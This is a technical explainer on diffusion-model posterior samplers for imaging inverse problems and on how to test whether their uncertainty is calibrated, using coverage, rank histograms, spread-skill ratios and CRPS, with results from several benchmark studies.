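p(x_t | y) = Σ_i v_i 𝒩(x_t; a_t x⁽ⁱ⁾, b_t² I)

Each example gets a weight v_i proportional to the probability of the measurement if that example were the truth. At any fixed noise level, the error falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. The formula needs more examples as the noise approaches zero, where it can only return the examples themselves. It therefore can't supply new images, but it can serve as a reference for checking the intermediate steps of other samplers.

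Each test signal is a single number, so the results can be plotted on a graph. The tests also use the exact prior score, which rules out a badly trained network as the cause of any failure.

In one test, the prior had peaks at −1.7 and 2.3, and a direct measurement with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 gave 0.3. The true posterior had one peak, as did the result from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), but the DPS peak was too narrow. A common version of DPS sets the guidance strength by hand instead of deriving it from the noise. At a strength of 0.01, its samples were indistinguishable from samples of the prior. At strengths above 0.2, the peak was in the right place but again too narrow.

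The Gaussian methods, by contrast, sometimes returned values from other peaks of the prior even when the measurement left only one plausible answer. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to too much spread at intermediate noise levels. Some samples drift far from the values that fit the measurement, into regions where the prior score dominates.

A prior with several peaks was enough to cause these failures, even with a linear operator, Gaussian noise and a posterior with a single peak. Researchers had commonly blamed nonlinear operators or posteriors with several peaks. Most collections of real images contain many distinct types of image, so priors with several peaks arise easily.

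Nonlinear measurements gave worse results. In one case, the signal can take five values and the sensor records its square, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Given a reading of 1.09, −0.7 and 1.3 each have a probability of about 49%, and 0.3 has just under 2%. DPS produced only one of the two main answers. Burns and Fridovich-Keil then tried 25 guidance strengths from 0.01 to 0.49. All of them produced 0.3 too often, and none produced −0.7 close to 49% of the time. In another case, 2.5 was virtually the only plausible answer given the measurement, yet DPS rarely produced it, and the hand-tuned version never did at strengths above 0.13.

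The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in full-sized images. Errors during sampling also do not always reach the final samples. With the same five values and a direct reading of 0.3, DPS had the wrong spread at intermediate noise levels but ended at the right answer.

*Principled Probabilistic Imaging using Diffusion Models as Plug-and-Play Priors* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a test on images. The test used half as many measurements as pixels and a Gaussian prior, for which the true posterior has a formula. Over 1,000 samples, DPS estimated the mean image accurately, but its map of standard deviations was far from the correct one, an error that checking only the mean would have missed.

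### Better samplers and their costs

Wu and colleagues' method, PnP-DM, avoids the intermediate likelihood by keeping two versions of the image, x and z, and penalizing the difference between them with the term ‖x − z‖²/2ρ². One step draws a z that fits the measurement and stays near x. The next treats z as a noisy image with noise level ρ and uses the diffusion model to draw a clean x from it. As ρ shrinks, the distribution of x approaches the posterior. A small ρ also makes each move small, so the program starts with a large ρ and gradually lowers it.

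In the test with the known posterior, PnP-DM's standard deviations closely matched the correct ones. On fourfold super-resolution of faces, the average of 20 samples had a PSNR of 29.60 dB, only slightly above the 29.45 dB for DPS. The methods differed more clearly in Fourier phase retrieval, where an image and its 180° rotation fit the data equally well. PnP-DM found both orientations of a test face, while each of the competing methods shown missed at least one. In a simulated black-hole problem with two known types of solution, PnP-DM found both, while DPS samples fell into three groups, two of which did not fit the measurements. PnP-DM must process the whole image at every step, which could require a lot of computation for three-dimensional scans, and its theory does not cover errors in the measurement step for nonlinear operators.

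Geyfman and colleagues estimate the integral itself. They prove that, unless the likelihood is constant, the DPS approximation is wrong for some x_t whenever a realistic signal maximises the likelihood. Extra computation cannot remove that error. Their own method draws K possible clean images from the current x_t and weights each by how well it explains the measurement:

E[x₀ | x_t, y] ≈ Σ_i w_i x⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = p(y | x⁽ⁱ⁾)

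As K grows, the estimate approaches the correct value if the candidates come from the right distribution. To save time, the method can draw them with a one-step generator. There is no proof that this shortcut works, but it performed as well as full diffusion runs in the paper's comparison.

The samplers were tested on five statistical problems with known posteriors. A classifier tried to distinguish each sampler's output from correct samples, so a score of 0.5 meant the classifier could only guess. The new method averaged 0.527 and DPS 0.803, while a conventional Markov chain sampler scored 0.553. These problems had simple priors with known formulas, which made the candidates easy to draw.

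On black-hole images with a learned prior, the method reached a PSNR of 27.08 dB, compared with 25.86 dB for DPS. It needed 65,536 candidates per step and about six hours per image, while DPS took 24 seconds. With 128 candidates per step, it took 48 seconds but scored 25.36 dB, below DPS. PSNR does not measure whether the samples have the right spread, so the evidence for calibration comes mainly from the five small problems.

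The method also needs some candidates to fit the measurement. Noise-free super-resolution is the worst case, because a random candidate almost never matches 1,024 block averages exactly, so every weight is zero. Geyfman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their super-resolution test consists of example pictures.

Aghapour and colleagues designed their remedy for noise-free linear measurements. Their sampler starts at an intermediate noise level instead of from pure noise. It fixes the measured part of the image at a correctly noised value, then moves the image at random in the unmeasured directions, guided by the prior score. This extra mixing lets the sampler reach other images that fit the measurement before denoising begins. They bound the error of the denoising stage by how much the measured and unmeasured parts still depend on each other at the chosen noise level.

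One example uses three possible points in a plane: (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 5). The point (0, 5) has a probability of 75%, and the other two have 12.5% each. A measurement then shows that the two coordinates are equal, which rules out (0, 5). Under DDNM-style correction, the excluded point still distorted the samples. With extra mixing, both remaining points appeared in the right pattern.

For images, they split 100 network evaluations equally between mixing and denoising and compared the results with 100 evaluations of DDNM. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures enlarged eightfold, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of outputs is from real images, fell from 60.7 to 45.6. LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the originals, fell from 0.324 to 0.292. Both measures also improved on faces and churches. But neither shows whether the method fixes the error it is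 meant to fix, which is getting the odds between different reconstructions of the same input wrong.

The noise level also has to be low enough for the measurement to influence the unmeasured directions, but high enough for the image to move between alternatives. In the four-pixel example with readings of 10 and 11, no level meets both requirements, because noise low enough to distinguish the readings is far too low for the image to jump from bright on the left to bright on the right.

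### Checking a set of samples

The easiest check is to apply the forward operator to every sample and compare the result with y. If the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, ‖y − Ax̂‖²/σ² should on average equal the number of measurements. With 1,024 measurements, its standard deviation across cases is about 45. A much larger value means that the sample does not fit the data, while repeatedly getting much smaller values means that the sampler is reproducing noise. This check would have caught the two groups of DPS black-hole samples that did not match the data.

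As in the four-pixel example, fitting the measurement is no evidence for the unmeasured detail. Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini (2026), in *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures*, describe a version of DDNM that mixes the current null-space estimate with the one from the previous step and can also extrapolate beyond the earlier estimate. They prove that, with an exact pseudoinverse and noise-free data, the result fits the measurement perfectly for any mixing coefficient, even though different coefficients give different fine detail.

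The next check is to change the random seed and the guidance strength. If a small bright spot appears in 30% of samples at one strength and 5% at another, the program has not established the spot's probability, and neither figure belongs in a report without further testing. The strength is usually chosen by image accuracy, which could favour a setting with too little spread. In Syarubany's tests of DPS on fourfold super-resolution, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, a measure combining PSNR and structural similarity rose from 1.16 at a strength of 0.2 to 1.40 at 0.9. Raising the strength is also not equivalent to assuming a less noisy sensor. Geyfman and colleagues show that a change in the assumed noise would have to apply inside the integral, to each clean image, whereas the guidance setting multiplies the score afterwards.

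Near-identical samples can mean that the measurement determines the image or that the sampler has collapsed. To tell which, you can test the sampler on a case with a known ambiguity, such as an image and its rotation in phase retrieval. For super-resolution, you can take a real image, add a null-space change that gives another realistic image, and check whether the sampler ever returns both. On small problems, the finite-sample formula of Burns and Fridovich-Keil also gives the correct odds.

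The number of samples you need depends on the quantile you want to report. If the sampler is correct, the truth is equally likely to fall at any rank among K samples of a continuous quantity, so the range from the smallest to the largest contains the truth with probability (K − 1)/(K + 1). You need at least 19 samples for a 90% range, 39 for 95% and 199 for 99%. These are minimums, and ranges based on so few samples vary considerably from run to run. To estimate a probability of 5%, 100 samples give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and 1,000 give about 0.7.

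For the black-hole images, drawing 1,000 samples would take about seven hours with DPS, two days with calibrated guidance at 512 candidates per step, and about 250 days at 65,536 candidates. Drawing more samples from DPS would make its quantiles more stable, but they would converge to the quantiles of the wrong distribution.

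## Testing whether the spread matches real errors

Testing whether a sampler's spread matches its real errors requires many cases where the truth is known. A single case can't show whether events given a 90% probability happen 90% of the time.

### Credible regions and coverage

A credible region at level c is a set of signals C(y) to which the posterior gives probability c:

P(X ∈ C(y) | Y = y) = c

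For one pixel, the region is usually an interval, such as the middle 90% of the sampled values. For a whole image, it can be the highest-density region, which is the smallest one possible, or a ball around the posterior mean that takes in a fraction c of the samples. Coverage is the share of cases in which the region contains the truth as both the signal and the measurement vary:

coverage = P(X ∈ C(Y))

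If the posterior is correct, a region with posterior probability c has coverage c whatever its shape, because the true answer lies in the region with probability c given any measurement. But a posterior can be wrong even when it is computed exactly from a formula. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026) notes that Gaussian posteriors for brain activity can be miscalibrated because the model does not match reality or because its settings were learned from the data.

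Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, give a procedure for measuring coverage:

1. Draw a true signal at random from a test set.
2. Simulate its measurement, including noise.
3. Run the method on the measurement alone and form its credible region at level c.
4. Record a hit if the region contains the true signal and a miss if it does not.
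5. Repeat N times and divide the number of hits by N.

The measured coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/N), where c is the level being tested and N is the number of repetitions. At a level of 95%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for 100 repetitions and 0.4 for 2,500. *TILING I* (2026), which reconstructs the initial conditions of the universe, tested 100 simulations and plotted bands around the ideal curve to show how much variation to expect by chance.

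The choice of test cases determines which errors the test can find. Signals drawn from the method's own prior can reveal only errors in its calculations. Real images with simulated measurements can also reveal errors in the prior, and real pairs of images and measurements can also reveal errors in the forward operator and noise model.

Coverage can also be counted over pixels. *Bregman geometry-aware split Gibbs sampling for Bayesian Poisson inverse problems* (2025) computes an interval for each pixel and maps the lowest level at which the interval contains the true value. One image then gives thousands of hits and misses, but they aren't independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. Easy pixels can also inflate the measured coverage. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) leaves out signals that barely change,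 because every method covers them. The black background of a medical scan should be left out for the same reason.

Coverage of a whole image is a much stricter test. If the errors in a 96×96 greyscale image are independent, Gaussian and equally large, the distance from the posterior mean to the truth combines 9,216 errors, so it hardly varies from case to case. Consider a ball around the posterior mean, sized from the sampler's spread to contain the truth 95% of the time. If the spread is 3% too small, the ball contains the truth less than 1% of the time, and if it is 3% too large, the ball almost always does. Correlated errors weaken this effect, but whole-image coverage near 0% or 100% is still a poor measure of how large the error in the spread is.

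### Where the truth ranks among the samples

Ranking the truth among the samples tests all levels together, whereas coverage tests one at a time. The ranking uses a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of one pixel or the width of a blood vessel, calculated for the truth and for each of K samples. If the sampler is correct, the truth is one more draw from the same posterior. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026), which reconstructs images of stars, describes the truth as exchangeable with the samples, so every rank is equally likely.

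This is where the earlier formula for the range of K samples comes from. With ten samples, the truth is the smallest or the largest of the 11 values with probability 2/11, so the range contains it with probability

1 − 2/11 = 9/11 ≈ 82%

Even with a perfect sampler, the range of ten samples misses the true value in nearly one case in five, so it doesn't mark the limits of what is possible. If the posterior is Gaussian and the samples have half the correct spread, the range contains the true value only about 54% of the time.

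The 82% figure does not apply to quantities with only a few possible values. In the four-pixel example with even odds, ten samples of the top-left pixel nearly always include both 0 and 20, so their range contains the truth in 99.9% of cases.

A rank histogram shows how often the truth takes each of the K + 1 possible ranks. The rank of a true value x among samples x₁ to x_K is

r = 1 + (number of samples below x)

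A calibrated sampler gives a flat rank histogram. If the samples have too little spread, the truth often falls outside them and the counts pile up at both ends. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle, and if the samples are consistently too low, the truth tends to get the highest ranks. These shapes are easy to mix up. Ranks away from the ends indicate too much spread, but *Voxel-wise Bayesian Estimation for Multi-Population Positronium Lifetime Imaging* (2026) describes them as a sign of overconfidence. Counts can also pile up at both ends when the samples are too high for some inputs and too low for others.

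Simulation-based calibration uses the same ranks but draws the true signals from the sampler's own prior. You draw a signal from the prior, simulate its measurement, run the sampler, record the rank and repeat. The test relies on the fact that posteriors averaged over all possible measurements give back the prior:

∫ p(x | y) p(y) dy = p(x)

Since the true signals follow the assumed prior exactly, an uneven histogram indicates a fault in the approximation or the code. A flat histogram does not show whether the prior describes real images.

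Even a program that ignored the measurement and returned random draws from the prior would produce a flat histogram, because the truth is also a random draw from the prior. DDNM has a milder version of this problem in the four-pixel example. For readings of 10 and 11, it returns bright left about 70% of the time instead of 50% and 90%. Bright left is also the truth in 70% of all cases. If you rank the cases by which side is bright and break ties at random, the histogram is flat, although the stated probability is wrong for both readings. Separate histograms for the two readings would reveal the error.

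Both *TILING I* and the study of star images also use the TARP test, which extends ranks to whole images. It picks a reference image at random and ranks the true image by its distance from that reference. In theory, this can detect any departure from correct coverage if the reference positions vary enough, but *TILING I* notes that practical versions work less well because of the large number of dimensions.

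### Comparing spread with error

The spread-skill ratio compares the typical spread with the typical error of the average reconstruction:

ratio = √((K + 1)/K) × √(mean sample variance) / (RMSE of the sample mean)

The ratio of spread to error is the spread of K samples multiplied by √((K + 1)/K) and divided by the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of their average over many cases. If the posterior has variance s², the expected squared error of that average is s² from the truth's own variation plus s²/K from the variation of the average. The factor √((K + 1)/K), which is 1.05 for ten samples, corrects for the second part, so a calibrated sampler has a ratio of 1 for any number of samples. A ratio below 1 means that the errors are larger than the spread implies, because of too little spread, a bias, or both.

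The ratio depends only on averages of squares, so it can equal 1 even when the distribution has the wrong shape. For the top-left pixel in the original four-pixel example, samples from a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 10 give a ratio of 1, although the pixel's true value is always 0 or 20. The ratio can also be close to 1 when errors for different inputs cancel. With DDNM's 70% probability for both readings and many samples per case, the top-left pixel has a ratio of 0.85 for a reading of 10 and 1.27 for a reading of 11, but 1.02 overall.

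The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole predicted distribution of one quantity against the true value x:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz = E|X̂ − x| − ½ E|X̂ − X̂′|

F is the predicted cumulative distribution, 1[z ≥ x] is 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise, and X̂ and X̂′ are two independent samples. Lower scores are better. In the second form, the first term raises the score with distance from the truth, and the second lowers it with spread, but only enough that the correct posterior scores best on average. For a method that always returns one value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

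In the original example, the correct posterior for the top-left pixel has an average CRPS of 5. The posterior mean scores 10, and so does a program that always answers "bright left". For the two readings, the correct probabilities average 3.49 and DDNM's average 4.33. CRPS therefore detects an error that the histogram and the overall spread-skill ratio miss. But a calibrated method could also score 4.33 on a harder problem, so the score means little unless methods are compared on the same cases.

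Computing CRPS separately for each pixel also fails to detect wrong combinations of pixel values. A sampler that set each of the four pixels to 0 or 20 by a separate coin toss would get the best possible average score for every pixel, but only two of the 16 blocks it can produce occur in the scenes.

| Check | Result for a calibrated sampler | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
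| Coverage at one level | The stated level | Regions too small or too large at that level | Errors at other levels |
| Rank histogram | Flat | Wrong spread and consistent bias | Errors that cancel between inputs |
| Simulation-based calibration | Flat | Faults in the sampler or its code | An unrealistic prior, or samples that ignore the measurement |
| Spread-skill ratio | 1 | Average spread that does not match average error | Wrong shape, or spread in the wrong cases |
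| CRPS | Lowest expected score | Any wrong distribution for a single quantity, given enough cases and a better method for comparison | Wrong relations between pixels |

### Accurate images with 0% coverage

Thong and colleagues applied their procedure to five methods for deblurring 96×96 photographs of animals and vehicles, with 2,500 repetitions. Two had hand-designed priors: a Gaussian smoothness model and total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A third had a learned convex penalty. The fourth, PnP-ULA, takes random steps guided by a denoising network, and the fifth, DDRM, was the only diffusion model. The experiment took about 1,100 GPU hours.

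| Method | PSNR | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothness | 30.1 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total variation | 31.7 dB | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Learned convex penalty | 32.0 dB | 91.2% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| PnP-ULA | 33.0 dB | 89.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| DDRM | 43.0 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

DDRM produced by far the most accurate images, but its 95% regions almost never contained the truth. Total variation's regions were too large and always contained the truth. Thong and colleagues considered total variation more reliable for judging uncertainty because they generally prefer a slightly overcautious method to an overconfident one.

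PnP-ULA's coverage at the 95% level is close to correct, at 91.7%, but its coverage rises only from 89.6% to 93.1% as the stated level goes from 80% to 99%. About 7% of the true images lie outside the 99% region, when only 1% should, and about 10% lie outside the 80% region, when 20% should. The regions are too large for most images and far too small for a minority, and the two errors partly cancel at 95%.

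DDRM's measured coverage is biased downward because Thong and colleagues used the same 100 samples to find the centre of the ball and to set its radius. The samples are slightly closer to their own average than a new draw would be, so the ball is too small. In a colour image with 27,648 independent and equally large errors, this bias alone would reduce a perfect sampler's coverage to about 24% at the 95% level and a little under half at 99%. It therefore cannot account for DDRM's 0.9%. Using half the samples for the centre and the other half for the radius would remove the bias.

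The task was also easy, since the blur averaged each pixel with its immediate neighbours and the noise was low. If the blur wraps around at the edges of the image, it completely removes only about 4% of the spatial frequencies, whereas 8×8 block averaging leaves more than 98% of the directions in image space unmeasured. The experiment shows that a diffusion sampler can be badly overconfident even on an easy problem, but the experiment's coverage figures do not apply to super-resolution.

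### Tests with a known posterior

A test on photographs can't show whether a bad result comes from the prior or the sampler, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) avoided this problem by using synthetic signals. Each signal is a sequence of 64 numbers, built by adding up random steps from a known distribution. They used six step distributions, some with rare but enormous jumps. For all six, Gibbs sampling, an older technique, can draw from the correct posterior, so its samples provide a gold standard for comparison.

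The four problems were removing noise, removing blur, filling in missing values and reconstructing a signal from part of its frequencies. The three diffusion samplers were DPS; DiffPIR, which pulls each clean estimate towards the measurement; and DPnP, which works much like PnP-DM. Each sampler ran once with a trained denoising network and once with an oracle denoiser that used Gibbs samples.

For each of 1,000 test signals, Zach and colleagues drew 50 samples and tested the 90% highest-density region. The results below are for removing blur. The last three columns give the trained network's figure first, then the oracle's.

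| Distribution of steps | Gold standard | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 89% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 12% / 12% |
| Laplace | 90% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 7% |
| Some steps exactly zero (Bernoulli–Laplace) | 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 31% |
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | 91% | 100% / 83% | 97% / 92% | 50% / 6% |
| Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | 91% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 6% |
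| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 91% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 7% / 6% |

The other three problems gave similar results. The gold standard's coverage ranged from 86% to 92% across all four. The best coverage from a diffusion sampler with Gaussian steps was 67%, which DPnP reached on noise removal with the oracle denoiser.

For Gaussian, Laplace and the milder Student-t steps, the oracle made almost no difference, so errors in the trained network can't be the main cause. The samplers' approximations and settings are more likely causes. Zach and colleagues chose the settings that minimised the mean squared error of the averaged samples, which doesn't measure whether the spread is correct. They also kept the settings chosen for the trained network when they switched to the oracle. Other settings might give better coverage.

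A coverage of 0% is somewhat more informative here than for a photograph, because there are fewer dimensions. For a Gaussian posterior with 64 dimensions, samples whose spread is 30% too small in every direction would cover the truth in less than 1% of cases.

The 100% results are no better. A highest-density region contains every signal at least as probable as a cutoff, and here the samples determine the cutoff. If all the samples are very improbable, the cutoff is so low that the true signal is easily above it. As Zach and colleagues point out, 50 copies of one absurd signal would have 100% coverage. Something like this probably happened when some of the true steps were exactly zero, because a diffusion sampler tends to return small nonzero steps instead.

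Even coverage close to the 90% target could be misleading. Only three of the 144 combinations of problem, step distribution, sampler and denoiser in the full results had coverage within five percentage points of the target. All three involved the Student-t distribution with the most extreme jumps, and their average squared errors were 3, 23 and 24 dB above the minimum, where 24 dB is a factor of about 250.

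In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification of Plug-and-Play Diffusion Priors for Inverse Problems Solving*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine solvers on signals of 16 numbers whose prior had two Gaussian peaks. In the first experiment, the solvers only had to remove noise. For each of 20 measurements, Qiu and colleagues drew 100 samples and formed a 95% interval for each number. Several solvers had a root-mean-square error of about 0.5, but their coverage, the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, ranged from roughly 10% to 95%. DDRM, PnP-DM and MCG-Diff came close to 95% with intervals of moderate width. DAPS also came fairly close, but with much wider intervals. The intervals from DPS, DDNM and DiffPIR contained the true values too rarely.

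In the second experiment, the measurement recorded some directions and completely missed others. PnP-DM had too much variance in both. DDNM and DiffPIR had nearly the right variance in the unmeasured directions but too little in the measured ones, so they understated the uncertainty due to noise.

Good calibration on one problem is weak evidence of good calibration on another. DDRM did well in Qiu and colleagues' test but scored 0% in the deblurring test. Qiu and colleagues made their test easier by using 16 numbers, no blur and a separate interval for each number. Zach and colleagues also warn that priors made of a few Gaussian peaks lack the extreme values found in real images and can make samplers look better than they are. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) tested methods for filling in missing energy readings from a particle detector.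 DDRM was again competitive in accuracy but overconfident, while RePaint, another diffusion method, had much better coverage.

### Why PSNR and FID do not establish calibration

Pulling a sampler's draws towards the posterior mean raises its PSNR. If you shrink the deviations of correct posterior samples from that mean by a factor s, their expected squared error is (1 + s²) times the minimum. Halving the spread lowers the error from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum and raises the PSNR by 2 dB. For a Gaussian posterior, the same change cuts the coverage of a 95% interval to 67%.

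The PSNR of the averaged samples does not have this bias, but it does not measure spread. In Zach and colleagues' deblurring test with Gaussian steps, DiffPIR's average reconstruction was within 0.07 dB of the best possible, yet its 90% regions covered the truth 0% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between PSNR and spread in a simulated scattering problem, where the task is to recover an object from the waves it scatters. When they increased the number of candidates in MCG-Diff from 16 to 64, its PSNR barely changed (27.35 to 27.29 dB), but its average pixel variance quadrupled. When they halved the number of receivers, DDRM's PSNR fell from 31.1 to 26.9 dB, and its variance dropped by more than half when it should have grown. The true posterior is unknown in this problem, so these results don't establish which variances were correct, but they do show that the spread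 can't be judged from a high or stable PSNR.

FID has a different weakness. It compares outputs with real images only as two collections, without matching each output to its measurement. In the earlier single-number example, any test of this kind would give the estimate Y/√2 a perfect score. But that estimate is always the same for a given measurement, so its spread is zero and an interval built from its samples would never contain the truth. Thong and colleagues also conclude from DDRM's overconfidence that FID is not a reliable guide to posterior sampling, although they did not calculate FID for their deblurred images.

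### Correct on average and wrong for a particular input

Coverage, ranks and the spread-skill ratio are all averages over test cases, so they can hide failures in a small group of cases. Suppose 2% of scans contain a rare lesion, and a method's 95% intervals for the lesion's size always miss the true value. If the intervals cover the truth in 96.9% of the other scans, overall coverage is still about 95%. Thong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025), a study for a planned gravitational-wave observatory, likewise calls correct average coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a method can cover too much in some regions and too little in others.

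In the study of star images, one method's samples had too much spread for reconstructions that matched the true star poorly and too little for the rest. A single figure for all the reconstructions would have combined these opposite errors.

A method can also achieve correct coverage without adjusting its intervals to each case. In the electricity study, a least-squares method was calibrated on all four power systems, but only because its intervals were wide. A Gaussian method had nearly correct coverage, but it used the same posterior covariance every hour, so its intervals were as wide in easy hours as in hard ones. The study's diffusion model did adapt, and its 90% intervals covered the true value between 88.6% and 93.5% of the time on every system. At intermediate levels, however, its coverage on one of the larger systems was up to 14 percentage points too high.

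To find such failures, you can check groups of test cases separately. The groups should be based on something a user will know in practice, such as the measurement, the type of scanner or the predicted spread. If cases with twice the predicted spread don't have about twice the error, the spread is a poor guide to which reconstructions to trust. You can also group cases by the truth, such as scans with and without a lesion, to see which kinds have the largest errors. But even a perfect Bayesian method may not have 95% coverage in each of those groups, because the group is not one of its inputs.

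Coverage can be estimated only roughly in small groups. At 90% coverage, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points with 400 independent cases, but 6.7 points with 20 cases of a rare disease. With only 20 cases, a method whose true coverage is 75% would often look acceptable.

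## What the spread contains and what it leaves out

A coverage test can show that a sampler's spread is too small, but not what is missing from it. A reconstruction can be wrong because the forward operator discarded detail, the measurement was noisy, the network learned the prior imperfectly, or the program assumed the wrong blur, noise or kind of scene. Samples from one model differ only because of the lost detail and the noise. They all use the same network and assumptions, so errors in these can shift all the samples together without widening the spread.

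Each source of error has its own remedy. Repeated exposures reduce noise, a different kind of measurement can recover lost detail, more training data improves the network, and calibrating the instrument corrects the assumed blur.

### Separating lost detail from noise

Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, split the signal into a measured part a and an unmeasured part b, which lies in the null space. The noise-free measurement depends only on a. If the noise is independent of the signal, then p(y | a, b) = p(y | a), and Bayes' rule gives

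p(b | a, y) = p(b | a)

Once you know a, the measurement has nothing more to add about b. It informs b only indirectly, by narrowing down a.

Write m(a) for the average of b when a is known. The distance of b from its posterior mean has two parts:

b − E[b | y] = (b − m(a)) + (m(a) − E[b | y])

Square both sides and average over the posterior. For any fixed a, the first bracket averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes:

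Var(b | y) = E[Var(b | a) | y] + Var(m(a) | y)

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the intrinsic ambiguity, averaged over the values of a that remain plausible. The second is the uncertainty in b that arises because noise leaves a uncertain. Without noise, a is known exactly and the second term is zero.

Intrinsic ambiguity depends on the prior as well as the forward operator, and it can differ between measurements. In the four-pixel example with readings of 10 and 11, b is the difference between the top-left pixel and the block's mean. For a reading of 10, b is +10 or −10 with equal odds, so its variance is 100. For a reading of 11, b is +11 or −11 with nine-to-one odds, so its variance is about 44. If noise made the two readings impossible to tell apart, the first term would be the average of these variances, about 72. The second would be about 19, because m(a) is 0 for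 one reading and 8.8 for the other. The total would be about 91, so learning that the reading was exactly 10 would raise the variance to 100. Removing noise reduces the variance on average, but it can increase the variance in a particular case.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose a has mean 0 and variance 1, and the instrument records it with a noise variance of 0.25. The unmeasured part is b = a plus independent variation with a variance of 0.5. For Gaussian quantities the inverse variances add, so

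1 / Var(a | y) = 1/1 + 1/0.25 = 5

and the posterior variance of a is 0.2. Since m(a) = a, noise contributes 0.2 to the variance of b and intrinsic ambiguity contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Averaging 100 repeats of the measurement would lower the total to about 0.502, and no number of repeats could bring it below 0.5.

Suppose the model learned an intrinsic variance of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and everything else is correct. Its total variance is then 0.3, so its 95% interval extends 1.96 × √0.3, or 1.07, on either side of the mean. The true standard deviation is √0.7, or 0.84, so the interval covers b only about 80% of the time.

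| Noise variance | True variance of b | Reported variance | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62% |

Coverage gets worse as the instrument gets better, even though the model's mistake is the same in every row. Noise adds variance that the model predicts correctly, which partly hides the missing 0.4. A model that nearly passes a coverage test on noisy scans could therefore fail badly on clean ones.

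Two errors can also cancel. A program could have the right average for b but put the variance of a at 0.6 and the intrinsic variance at 0.1. Both variances would be wrong, but their total of 0.7 would be correct, so the program's intervals for b would have the right coverage.

To test the intrinsic part alone, Guo and colleagues use one network to estimate a from the measurement and a second to draw samples of b given a. Suzuki and colleagues' EEG method divides the signal in the same way, but to improve the estimate rather than to test it. When the truth is known, you give the second network the true a and compare its samples with the true b, which removes the effects of noise and of the first network. Because b has too many dimensions to rank directly, Guo and colleagues apply simulation-based calibration to two summary numbers: the overall size of b, and its largest coordinate divided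 by that size, which measures how concentrated b is. On a Gaussian problem with 64 unmeasured dimensions, a diffusion model's variances averaged 98.5% of the correct ones, and both rank histograms were close to flat.

### Adding noise to MRI scans

Guo and colleagues used knee scans from a single receiver coil to show the two parts of the variance. They kept 25% of the spatial frequencies and trained a diffusion model to supply what the other 75% would have contributed to the image. They then added increasing amounts of noise to the recorded frequencies of 50 slices not used in training.

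The spread of the missing part stayed constant when the model received the true measured part, because the added noise never reached the model, but it grew with the noise when the model received the noisy version. Guo and colleagues prove that the noise's contribution to the spread is at most proportional to the noise variance, provided that a small change in the measured part cannot cause a disproportionately large change in the model's average answer.

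Someone planning a scan can use the gap between the two curves to estimate how much of the spread repeated acquisitions could remove, and the lower curve to estimate how much would remain until the scanner recorded more frequencies. Both estimates come from the model, and the experiment did not compare them with a correct posterior. A model that had learned too little variation would also produce a flat lower curve, but at the wrong level. The experiment also scattered the noisy inputs around the true measured part instead of drawing them from the posterior for that part. In the Gaussian example, that would give a noise contribution of 0.25 instead of 0.2.

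### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Brain-source imaging is a harder test because so much of the signal is unmeasured. Guo and colleagues simulated 60 EEG sensors and 4,699 possible sources, which leaves at least 4,639 unmeasured directions. Each simulated brain had one to three patches of activity. Two systems used the same network for the measured part of the signal. One used a diffusion model for the unmeasured part, and the other used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns a random code into a sample in a single pass.

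Over 450 test cases, the average of 200 samples correlated with the true activity at 0.698 for the diffusion model and 0.693 for the VAE, so the two performed about equally well by this measure. But the rank histograms showed that the diffusion model's samples of b were consistently too large and the VAE's too small. Both models also spread the activity too evenly, whereas the true activity was in compact patches.

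Maps of the variance across the brain revealed only some of this. The VAE's map was almost uniformly low, which was a clear warning sign. The diffusion model's map looked plausible because the variance was highest in deep regions and along the midline, where EEG is known to be less sensitive. An expert judging it by eye would have missed the error in the size of the variance.

The correlations agreed because averaging removes most of the variation between samples. Across all the combinations that Guo and colleagues tried, accuracy depended mainly on the network for the measured part. The expected square of b's size is the squared length of the mean plus the total variance, so samples can be too large either because they vary too much or because their average is too large. The test also requires a known linear operator and training cases with known answers, and it still relies on the simulator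 describing brain activity correctly.

### Uncertainty about the learned model

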